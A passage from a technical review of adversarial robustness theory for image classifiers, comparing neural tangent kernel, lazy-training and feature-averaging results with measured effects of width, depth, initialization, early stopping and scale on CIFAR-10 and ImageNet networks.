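In the table, adversarial training on the frozen kernel from ordinary training reached 76.2% robust accuracy, 24 percentage points higher than full adversarial training. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They speculate that it helps to learn the global structure of the task before fitting the region around each image, or that training is more stable when only a linear model changes.

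In this setting, the output is exactly linear in the trained weights, so with the usual losses the adversarial loss is convex in those weights. The online-learning argument for convergence therefore applies even when the network is not very wide. Convexity also rules out bad local minima, so the failure of adversarial training on the initial kernel must come from unsuitable features or from slow, badly conditioned optimization.

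But the 76.2% figure needs a stronger test. PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks, and Loo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be effective against linearized ones. If the linearized network masks its gradients, PGD would miss adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made for centred classifiers were much less effective against the fully trained network than those made for ordinary or linearized networks. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers use different features, but weak attacks could produce the same pattern. Attacks that do not use gradients would help decide between these explanations.

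### Whole training runs and several methods

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-18 networks through 200 epochs of ordinary training and four forms of adversarial training: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, TRADES and TE (a variant that avoids robust overfitting). The attack budget was 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. They computed separate kernels for clean and attacked images.

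On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs and stayed almost constant until epoch 100. After the first cut in the learning rate, it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end of training. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed this later change because it covered only the early part of training. That may be true of Loo and colleagues' 100-epoch runs, but Tsilivis and Kempe also trained for 200 epochs. They kept the learning rate fixed, which more likely explains why their adversarial kernels stayed constant.

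The learning rate also affects the kernel in ordinary training. In measurements from *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates led to a final kernel that was better aligned with the labels, with more of this alignment in the leading eigenvectors.

Li and colleagues disagree with Loo and colleagues on two points. The first is the kernel's effective rank. Loo and colleagues found that it was higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Li and colleagues saw the same difference before epoch 100, but afterwards the effective rank was similar for ordinary, PGD and fast-gradient-sign training, and lower for TE. They conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness.

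Effective rank and concentration can rise together, although Loo and colleagues' finding that the first is higher may seem to conflict with Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that the second is. Concentration is calculated from squared eigenvalues, which makes the small ones negligible. For example, if one eigenvalue accounts for half the total and 499 equal ones share the rest, the top 20 have a concentration of 99.8% and the effective rank is 45. With 40 equal eigenvalues, both numbers are lower, at 50% and 40.

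The two papers also disagree about when the kernels from different training methods separate. Loo and colleagues describe the adversarial kernel as distinct from the ordinary one within the first 100 epochs. Li and colleagues found that all the methods they compared produced nearly the same kernel early in training, and that the kernels separated clearly only after the learning rate fell.

If so, the early epochs should not need adversarial examples. Li and colleagues tested this by training on clean images first and switching to TE later. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255:

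| Start of adversarial training | Training time (seconds) | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 18,000 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| After epoch 100 | 11,500 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| After epoch 140 | 8,900 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| After epoch 160 | 7,600 | 78.3 | 49.6 | 43.2 |

Omitting adversarial examples for the first 100 epochs lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.5 points. This result is stronger evidence than the kernel distances because it measures robustness directly and uses a more demanding attack than PGD. It also fits Loo and colleagues' finding that ordinary training produces a kernel that allows robust classifiers.

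For attacked images, kernel specialization was a better indicator of robustness than effective rank. It was close to 1 in the more robust networks, which suggests that these networks use features shared between classes. For clean images, it did not distinguish robust networks from others.

Li and colleagues also drew the initial weights from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. The kernels evolved similarly and the networks reached similar accuracy, with and without adversarial training, but their final kernels differed. The shape of the distribution may not be the cause, since two draws from the same distribution can also lead to different kernels in a finite network. The studies provide less evidence about width and depth, because Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, as did Loo and colleagues, while Tsilivis and Kempe used one architecture per dataset.

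### A stable kernel is not the initial kernel

In lazy training, as theory describes it, the kernel stays the same as it was at the random initial weights w₀. The kernel that stabilizes in these experiments has already adapted to the images and their labels. Both cases allow a linear approximation, but lazy training uses one around w₀, while the experiments need one around the weights reached after several epochs. A nearly constant kernel late in training is therefore not evidence for a theorem about the kernel at initialization.

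Loo and colleagues' results with frozen kernels show that the two kernels also perform very differently. Long (2021) had found a similar gap in *Properties of the After Kernel*, using support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in the kernel's features. On some two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a support vector machine was much more accurate with the kernel from after a few epochs of training than with the initial kernel.

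In the wide, lazily trained networks described earlier, attacks computed from the initial kernel worked as well as attacks computed from the network itself. However, Loo and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with the initial kernel of a ResNet-18 did not transfer at all to the fully trained network. They conclude that analyses based on the initial kernel may not describe adversarial examples in practical networks.

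Even the later phase is not strictly lazy. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the kernels of standard image networks under ordinary training. After about 2,000 steps, the kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow cone, meaning that its distance from any later reference point rose at first and then levelled off. They also switched networks to linearized training at different times and trained them that way until step 10,000. Test accuracy generally improved the later they switched, even after step 2,000, so the kernel's changes within the cone still helped. In one counterexample, the kernel never settled into a second phase.

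Even a small change in the tangent kernel can reduce robustness. Loo and colleagues took the kernel from epoch 10 of adversarial training and trained on clean images, either keeping the kernel frozen or letting it change under ordinary gradient descent from the same weights and a starting output of zero. At the lower of two learning rates, the unfrozen kernel moved by a distance of only 0.014, an angle of about 10 degrees. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same for both, but robust accuracy was 45.0% with the unfrozen kernel and 62.1% with the frozen one.

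These results limit which parts of the theory apply to adversarially trained finite networks. The formula for a kernel predictor holds for any fixed kernel, so it also applies to a learned kernel that is then frozen. Results based on a kernel derived from random weights, including the 2026 analysis by Hou and colleagues, do not cover a kernel that has adapted to the labels.

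## Width and initialization when the weights move far

A large output scale makes training lazy, whereas very small initial weights make it less so, because the output starts near zero and the weights must grow many times larger to fit the labels. After this growth, almost nothing remains of the steep random function that the network computed at initialization, which is what makes lazily trained networks vulnerable. Robustness then depends on the features the network learns, and in several settings gradient descent learns fragile features even though robust ones are available.

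### A condition for large relative movement

Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for training to be far from lazy. They divide the network's output by a factor α and draw the weights of layer l with standard deviation β_l. Suppose that

α ≫ (m^(3/2) Σ β_l)^L

and that the width m is much larger than the input dimension d. With high probability, every weight matrix then moves by many times its starting size at some point in training. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1, at least one label well away from zero, and training that reaches a low loss.

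The proof bounds the network's output by the product of the matrices' norms divided by α, so the network cannot fit its labels while all the norms stay small. Gradient flow also keeps the difference between the squared norms of any two layers constant, so the layers must grow together. For example, in a two-layer network with d = 784, m = 1,024, α = 1 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/m² in both layers, the first weight matrix starts with a norm of about 0.00085. For the network to output even 0.25, both matrices need a norm of about 0.5, so the first one has to grow nearly 600-fold.

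LeCun, He and NTK initialization do not meet the sufficient condition for non-lazy training, and Zhu and colleagues class them as lazy. But a network can fail this condition and still not be lazy, and at practical widths the tangent kernels of networks with standard initialization change greatly during training.

### Small gradients and small outputs

For two-layer networks with small starting weights, Zhu and colleagues also bound perturbation stability early in training. With n training examples, a standard deviation of m^(−c) in both layers, c at least 1.5 and m much larger than n², the bound is

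P/ε ≤ C · (√(n ln m) + n) / m^(c−1) · ( 1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−1/2) )

It falls as the network widens. For c = 2, the larger term in the last bracket gives a rate of m^(−1.5). They give the rate as m^(−2.5), which keeps only the smaller term.

More seriously, the proof treats the smallest eigenvalue of the expected tangent kernel as a constant, although by definition it is at most m^(1−2c)/2. With that value, the distance the proof allows the output weights to move is negative.

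Even a correct bound of this kind would be of little use for understanding robustness. The proof bounds the gradient by the sum of |a_j| ‖w_j‖ over the neurons, where a_j is a neuron's output weight and w_j its first-layer weight vector. The same sum bounds the output for an input of length 1. With n = 100, m = 1 million and c = 2, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ with constants dropped, so a network that satisfies it has outputs no larger than that and has learned practically nothing about labels of ordinary size.

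Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments for longer, training two-layer networks on MNIST for 50 epochs from either He initialization or weights with standard deviation 1/m². The networks with small starting weights had much lower perturbation stability, meaning that their outputs changed less, and it fell steadily with width instead of rising first. Two other starting scales gave the same trend, but their results differed less than the theorem predicts. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their bound is not tight.

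Their measurements of weight movement suggest that part of the gain came from smaller outputs. Movement relative to the starting weights first increased with width and then decreased. The starting matrices shrink as m^(−3/2), so wider networks need relative movement that grows as m^(3/2) to reach the same output. If doubling the width does not increase the relative movement, the largest possible output falls by a factor of about eight. The widest networks therefore probably ended with much smaller outputs. Without measured flip distances, the size of any real gain is unknown.

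They also trained a ResNet-110 with each initialization. On CIFAR-10, it reached 92.9% accuracy with He initialization and 92.1% with small initial weights, so starting small need not prevent learning. They did not report the robustness of these two networks.

### Robust networks that training does not find

In Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic setting with unlimited data, feature learning produced a network no steeper than its target. Classification can turn out differently. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained in both layers by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. These losses never reach zero, so the weights keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the direction of the full weight vector θ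 nevertheless converges. Its limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Training therefore favours networks that achieve a given margin with small weights. Because the weights grow without limit, training eventually leaves the lazy regime, whatever the initialization.

Vardi and colleagues assume n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with a fixed share in each class. They compare two networks:

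- A network with at least one neuron per example can classify all the examples correctly with flip distances of order √d, the largest order possible.
- In any network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a perturbation of order √(d/n) flips every training example.

The perturbation points along Σ y_i x_i, and its sign depends on the class. The same direction therefore works for all the examples and for every network that training might reach, which matches the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

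A small example illustrates the difference. Let the d training inputs be √d times the coordinate vectors, half of them in each class, and give each input its own neuron. In the robust network, each neuron has first-layer weights 2x_j/d and bias −1, so it is inactive at all the other inputs and in a neighborhood of each. A second network has weights x_j/d and no bias. Both networks output exactly ±1 on the training data, but the second has smaller weights, so it is a better solution to the margin problem. However, each input lies on the threshold of every other neuron in the second network. A perturbation of length 2√2 can slightly activate all the neurons of the opposite class, which together change the output from 1 to −1. For d = 3,072, flipping the sign of the robust network's output requires a perturbation of length at least 27.7.

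The theorem holds at any width. In experiments with as many random training points as input coordinates, flipping the output took a perturbation of nearly the same size for networks of width 100 to 8,000. Vardi and colleagues also trained on up to d^1.5 points, far more than the theorem covers. A single short perturbation still flipped all the points on the margin, which made up at least 92% of the data in the larger training sets. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than people train image classifiers.

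*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A network with one neuron per cluster classifies almost every new input correctly and has flip distances above √d/8. Networks at the limit of training are also accurate, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips almost every input. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has flip distances of order √d, so the data do not force this weakness.

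The theorem is weak at practical sizes. For perpendicular centres and d = 3,072, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, or 0.018. With nine clusters, √(d/k) is 18.5, while the robust network's guarantee is only 6.9. The theorem gives a gap between the two networks only when there are many clusters in a very high dimension.

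### Why neurons learn averages

For clustered data, a direct calculation shows why small weights favour fragile features. Rescale the inputs so that the cluster centres have length 1, and suppose that q clusters belong to the positive class. Giving each cluster its own neuron requires ½‖θ‖² = q for a margin of 1. A single neuron that points along the average of the centres achieves the same margin on all q clusters with ½‖θ‖² = √q. With five clusters, the two values are 5 and about 2.2. But the shared neuron responds to perturbations along all five centres, whatever the input, so an attacker can combine them.

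*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) traces the same implicit bias to the start of training. When the initial weights are very small, neurons change direction long before they grow. An active ReLU has slope 1 however far the input is from the neuron's direction, so every cluster that activates a neuron has equal influence on its direction. Min and Vidal conjectured that the important neurons in the trained ReLU network each align with the average centre of one of the two classes. Such a classifier withstands perturbations up to about 1/√k of an input's length, where k is the number of clusters, and fails just beyond that.

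*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved this conjecture for networks with fixed output weights and perpendicular centres. The proof tracks gradient descent from a small random initialization, so the theorem holds after a finite number of steps, unlike the KKT results. Each neuron's weights come close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. Accuracy is then nearly perfect without an attack but close to zero under one of order √(d/k).

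The proof requires an input dimension of at least order k¹⁰ and at least order k⁷ examples, where k is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and constants of 1, this means ten billion coordinates and ten million examples. But in simulations, averaging appeared with only 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples, so it occurs under much more general conditions than the proof covers.

### Separating the features

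Min and Vidal's remedy is a different activation. For an input x and weight vector w, their neuron outputs

φ(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is the ReLU. A larger p multiplies the response to an input of length 1 by a power of the cosine between x and w, so a neuron responds mainly to inputs close to its own direction. The penalty for the shared neuron is now q^(p/2), while the penalty for separate neurons is still q. The shared neuron therefore has the lower penalty when p is below 2 and the higher penalty when p is above 2. With five clusters and p = 3, the penalty is 11.2 for the shared neuron and 5 for the separate ones.

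Min and Vidal proved that a classifier of this form, with one neuron per cluster and p of at least 2, withstands perturbations up to about 0.71 times an input's length, however many clusters there are. They did not prove that training finds this classifier. For p of at least 3, they proved only that when the training data are the cluster centres themselves, neurons early in training avoid the average direction and tend to stay near individual centres. In simulations with ten clusters and 1,000 input coordinates, training found the robust solution.

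The activation also helped on real images. Networks of width 500 with ordinary He initialization learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and a larger p made them more robust to a strong gradient-based attack and slightly more accurate without an attack. The neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that a larger p keeps the hidden representations more varied.

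More detailed labels can also separate the features. Li and colleagues proved that if each example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier with flip distances of order √d. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on the two-class test than networks trained on two. However, Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the detailed labels perfectly, so these labels do not guarantee robustness.

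### Initial weight norms and training time

The KKT results do not depend on the starting weights, as long as training eventually fits the data. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, argue that the start matters a great deal. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations, but one theorem covers ordinary networks. After t epochs of gradient descent, an attack with budget ε changes the output by at most

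γ = ε · Π ( 2^t ‖W_0‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W_*‖ )

The product runs over the layers, W_0 is a layer's starting matrix, and W_* is the matrix that training converges to. Ennadir and colleagues conclude that larger starting weights and longer training make a network more vulnerable.

The bound does not support this conclusion. It multiplies the layers' norms, as the loose Lipschitz bounds for random networks do, and allows the distance to W_* to double at every step. For three layers and 50 steps, the doubling alone contributes a factor of about 10⁴⁵. Yet if training does converge to W_*, the norms approach those of W_* and the true sensitivity stops growing. A small learning rate slows the bound's growth but does not remove this problem. If the loss were strongly convex in the weights, a second version of the bound shows that the effect of the start would fade. A neural network's loss is not strongly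 convex, because exchanging two neurons turns one minimum into another.

The experiments are better evidence because they count changed predictions. Unlike perturbation stability, that count can't be improved by a smaller output scale alone. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on two citation datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, and let an attacker change 10% to 40% of the links. At the larger budgets, the attack succeeded 5 to 15 percentage points more often on networks whose initial weights had a larger variance. Accuracy under attack rose early in training and then declined, while accuracy without an attack levelled off. On MNIST, ordinary networks with different initializations had similar accuracy without an attack, but under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the best and worst initializations differed in accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

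Lazy training is a possible explanation, since larger starting weights leave more of the random starting function in place. Ennadir and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, so this explanation remains untested. It would be compatible with the KKT results, which describe the limit of very long training. Li and colleagues note that training can approach that limit as slowly as 1/ln t, so a network trained for an ordinary length of time may still depend on its starting weights.

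### Flip distances inside and outside the lazy regime

The flip distances below are for inputs of length √d. The last two rows are for perpendicular clusters with little noise:

| Network | Flip distance | Value for d = 3,072 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random two-layer ReLU network | Order 1 | 0.67 (median) |
| ReLU neurons aligned with class averages | √(d/k) | 17.5 |
| Min and Vidal's activation, one neuron per cluster | √(d/2) | 39 |

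On such data, replacing the random gradient with learned features makes the flip distance about 26 times longer, even if the network learns only averages. Leaving the lazy regime can therefore make a network much more robust, but not necessarily as robust as possible. The shortfall grows as √(k/2), and extra width does not remove it.

Averaging over ten clusters also cannot explain invisible perturbations, because the flip distance of 17.5 is 32% of the input's length. Even with 3,072 clusters, the most that can be perpendicular in this dimension, the flip distance would be 1.8% of the length. If averaging is a main cause of adversarial examples in photographs, networks must be combining hundreds or thousands of separate features. The experiments with ten classes do not test whether they do.

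## Predictions compared with adversarially trained image networks

The usual test case for adversarial training is a wide residual network (WideResNet) that classifies CIFAR-10 images under a max-norm attack with a budget of 8/255. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and about 46 million weights. Its residual blocks form three stages, which process the image at 32, 16 and 8 pixels per side. The 10 is a width factor, which raises the number of channels in these stages from 16, 32 and 64 to 160, 320 and 640. Few of the theorems cover such networks, so measurements on them show how far the theorems' conclusions hold outside the proven conditions.

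### Width

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. Their training loss was the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty for the change that an attack causes. They measured ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD, and stability, here the share of test images whose predicted class the attack could not change. The table gives their results for TRADES in per cent, first with the same λ for every network and then with the λ that gave each network its highest robust accuracy:

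| Width factor | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At the same λ, wider networks were less stable, and the largest input gradients that Wu and colleagues found during training also grew with width. This is consistent with the upper bounds near initialization, which grow as √m, but the effect is small. Under those bounds, the gradient could triple with a tenfold increase in width, while the share of unstable images rose only from 30.7% to 32.8%. With the standard form of adversarial training, that share rose from 33.5% to 38.4%.

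Raising λ made every network more stable and, in nearly all cases, less accurate on clean images. Wider networks needed a larger λ, but at the best λ for each, all three networks were equally stable. The whole gain in robust accuracy from 48.0% to 56.4% is therefore associated with higher accuracy on clean images. Stronger regularization can offset the loss of stability from added width, but the bounds have no term corresponding to λ. Even at λ = 6, the evidence that too much width lowers robust accuracy is weak, because the drop of 0.3 points between width factors 5 and 10 is within the variation between runs.

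The benefit of a larger λ depends on the attack. For the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 added 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.4 to 1.4 points under three other attacks.

Zhu and colleagues predict that extra width starts to help once a network is over-parameterized. WideResNet-34-10 has about 900 weights per training image, yet stability was still falling at that width, which contradicts the explanation in terms of over-parameterization. However, their formula peaks at a width of L³/2, which for 34 layers is about 19,700, or 30 times the network's largest number of channels. The measurements therefore cannot test the formula beyond its peak, where its value falls with width.

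### Depth

Huang and colleagues varied the number of residual blocks in WideResNet-34-10, which normally has five in each of its three stages. They adversarially trained networks with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. The five most robust had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in the three stages and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Among networks with about 20 million weights, accuracy under PGD attack differed by up to six percentage points.

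Huang and colleagues changed one stage of the network at a time. Robust accuracy rose when they removed blocks from the last stage and fell when they removed blocks from the first or second. Narrowing the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 helped about as much as removing blocks from it, but deleting the stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by two points.

The bounds for He initialization get worse with every added layer, but the most robust of the 125 networks has 17 blocks, two more than the standard network. The predicted loss of robustness with depth appears only in the last stage, so a formula that depends only on total depth cannot describe these results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also cites image experiments by Xie and Yuille in which greater depth improved robustness.

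Huang and colleagues also measured how steeply each block's output changed under attack. Their bound multiplies one factor per layer, so narrowing any layer should help. Narrowing the first stage made its own blocks less steep but not the whole network, which shows that the layers' effects do not simply multiply. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less steep but improved neither stability nor robust accuracy. This is possible because steepness affects predictions only in relation to the margin.

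The gains from moving capacity out of the last stage are modest. Huang and colleagues compared width factors of 20, 20 and 8 with a uniform factor of 12, which gives nearly the same number of weights. The non-uniform widths raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 1.6 points with four methods of adversarial training. The gain under all four methods is better evidence than the exact ranking of the 125 networks, since the top network may have placed first partly by chance.

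### Initialization

A direct test of the theory would compare adversarially trained networks whose starting weights differ only in variance. The closest experiment, in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), used a very narrow convolutional network on handwritten digits, with seven starting distributions and three optimizers. In 19 of the 21 combinations, accuracy ended at 11.35%, the score for labeling every digit a 1. One uniform distribution, combined with the Adam optimizer, reached 70.5% robust accuracy. A network four times as wide reached 91% under a different attack. The experiment therefore showed that initialization affected whether a barely trainable network learned anything, but did not measure its effect on the robustness of networks that train well.

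At more practical sizes, a ResNet-18 reached similar robust accuracy with Gaussian and uniform starting weights. Ennadir and colleagues found that larger starting weights also harmed robustness with uniform and orthogonal distributions, but they studied graph networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about image networks.

Starting from pretrained weights has a much clearer effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared adversarial training from random weights with adversarial training from weights learned by ordinary training on ImageNet. Both ran for 50 epochs with perturbations of up to 4/255. Across six architectures, the pretrained start raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, for example from 31.8% to 39.1% for a small vision transformer. Part of the gain may come from the longer total training.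 The pretrained start also made training more reliable. With heavy data augmentation, a convolutional network trained successfully only from pretrained weights.

The pretrained networks were not robust, but starting from them led to more robust networks than starting from random weights. In lazy training, a network that starts fragile stays fragile. The improvement agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary training produces a tangent kernel on which robust classifiers can be built.

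Without adversarial training, the weakness persists. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way inherit fragile features from their pretrained weights. Robust starting weights can help further. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) made adversarial training feasible for large perturbations by starting from a network already robust to smaller ones. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), robustly pretrained networks did better on five image tasks when the new output layer also started from robust weights instead of random ones. In all these experiments, the starting weights matter because of what they have learned, which the variance of a random distribution cannot describe.

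### Early stopping

Hou and colleagues concluded that wide, lazily trained networks need early stopping to be robust. Adversarially trained networks are also more robust when training stops early. A WideResNet-34-12 trained by Huang and colleagues had 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 46.1% at its last. Wu and colleagues attributed this late decline mainly to falling stability, since ordinary accuracy did not fall.

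The predicted effect of more data does not match the experimental result. In Hou and colleagues' theorem, an exact fit to noisy labels becomes more harmful as the amount of data grows. When Huang and colleagues added 500,000 images, the best and last checkpoints had almost the same accuracy, 61.0% and 60.9%. The network may have fitted this larger dataset less closely, and the training schedule was also different. The result therefore does not refute the theorem, but it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to when early stopping matters.

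### Model size and the current level of robustness

Larger networks are still more robust, but the gains are small unless the training data also grow. Huang and colleagues used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and widened a network eightfold, from 1 million to 68 million weights. Robust accuracy under PGD attack rose from 50.9% to 55.4%, with almost no gain beyond 38 million weights.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. For synthetic images of a given quality, they fitted the test loss with

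loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. For a fixed amount of computation C, one of their fits puts the best N in proportion to C^0.48 and the best D in proportion to C^0.52. The best network size therefore grows as D^0.92, nearly in proportion to the data. Using such estimates, they trained a network of 79 million weights that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point for the same computation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly found that for networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the gains from more data eventually diminish if model size stays fixed.

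Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also requires the number of parameters to grow in proportion to the number of examples. But the agreement is weak support for the law, because language models trained without adversarial attacks show nearly the same balance. The most robust network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study has roughly 1.2 weights per distinct synthetic image, while the law's formula gives 3,072 if one counts every input coordinate. This gap does not contradict the law, since a robust network need not fit its labels to below the noise level.

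That network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The fitted curves level off near 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Part of this limit comes from the attack itself. Three members of the team looked at the attacked images that had fooled the network and often could not recognize the original class either. Their average accuracy would have been 90.5% if they had classified all the other images correctly.

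More recent figures are only slightly higher. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose latest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. The most robust network had 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy, while the best network trained without attacks had 99.5% ordinary accuracy.

On ImageNet, scale has brought larger gains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their smaller transformer, trained on the same images, reached 69.8%, so the last increase in model size accounts for only 1.2 of the 11.4 points.

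### Prediction by prediction

| Prediction | Setting of the proof | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity grows with width, by at most √m (Wu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues) | Weights random or near their start | At fixed λ, ten times the width raises the share of unstable images from 30.7% to 32.8% | Direction matches, rate does not |
| Width improves stability in over-parameterized networks (Zhu and colleagues) | Lazy training without an attack | Stability still falls at 900 weights per image | Neither matches |
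| Extra width can reduce robustness (Hassani and Javanmard) | Adversarially trained random features, linear target | With the best λ, robust accuracy rises from 48.0% to 56.4% | Neither matches |
| A smooth fit needs parameters in proportion to the data (Bubeck and Sellke) | Any training that fits below the noise level | Best network size grows as D^0.92 | Direction and rate match, amount does not |
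| Depth reduces robustness under He initialization (Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues) | Random weights or lazy training | Extra blocks hurt in the last stage and help in the first two | Direction matches in the last stage only, rate does not |
| The starting variance decides whether depth helps (Zhu and colleagues) | Lazy training without normalization | No direct comparison | Untested |
| Networks near a fragile random start stay fragile | Two-layer lazy training | Fragile pretrained weights lead to 4.5 to 9.9 points more robust accuracy than random ones | Neither matches |
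| Early stopping preserves robustness (Hou and colleagues) | Lazy training on noisy labels | The best checkpoint is 3.1 points above the last, or 0.1 with 500,000 more images | Direction matches, dependence on data does not |

### Sources of the mismatches

The most basic difference is how far the weights move. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) calculates that, even for small two-layer examples, a network would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons before a theorem could guarantee lazy training, in which the weights barely move. WideResNet-34-10 has at most 640 channels per layer, and the tangent kernels of such networks change greatly during training.

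Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also removes the starting weights directly. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0002. With batches of 128 images, the direct contribution of the starting weights shrinks by a factor of about

exp(−29,300 × 0.1 × 0.0002 / (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.003

over the first 75 epochs, or 29,300 steps. The start can still influence the result through the path that training takes, but almost nothing remains of the random weights themselves. The theorems on lazy training use neither weight decay nor such large steps.

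Batch normalization divides each channel's signal by its standard deviation, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant does not change the output. In a WideResNet block, this applies to the first of the two convolutions. For that convolution, LeCun and He initialization therefore give the same function, and the starting variance affects only how quickly the weights change direction. The starting variance of the second convolution still matters because the block adds its output to the residual connection before the next normalization. Batch normalization also limits Huang and colleagues' explanation that weight decay improves robustness by lowering the variance of the weights.

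Residual connections weaken the effect of depth. A block's largest stretching factor is at most 1 plus the product of its layers' factors. If that product is 1, the bound for 15 blocks is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. If training and weight decay reduce the product to 0.1, the bound is 1.1¹⁵, or about 4. The harm depth can do therefore depends on the trained weights, which bounds based on the starting variance do not describe.

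The effect of training length depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, robust accuracy fell towards the end of 100 epochs. On ImageNet, with pretrained weights and heavy augmentation, Singh, Croce and Hein gained another 2.0 to 5.7 points by extending adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many synthetic images that the networks in their scaling study trained on most of them only once. Theorems about networks that exactly fit a fixed set of noisy labels do not describe such single-pass training.
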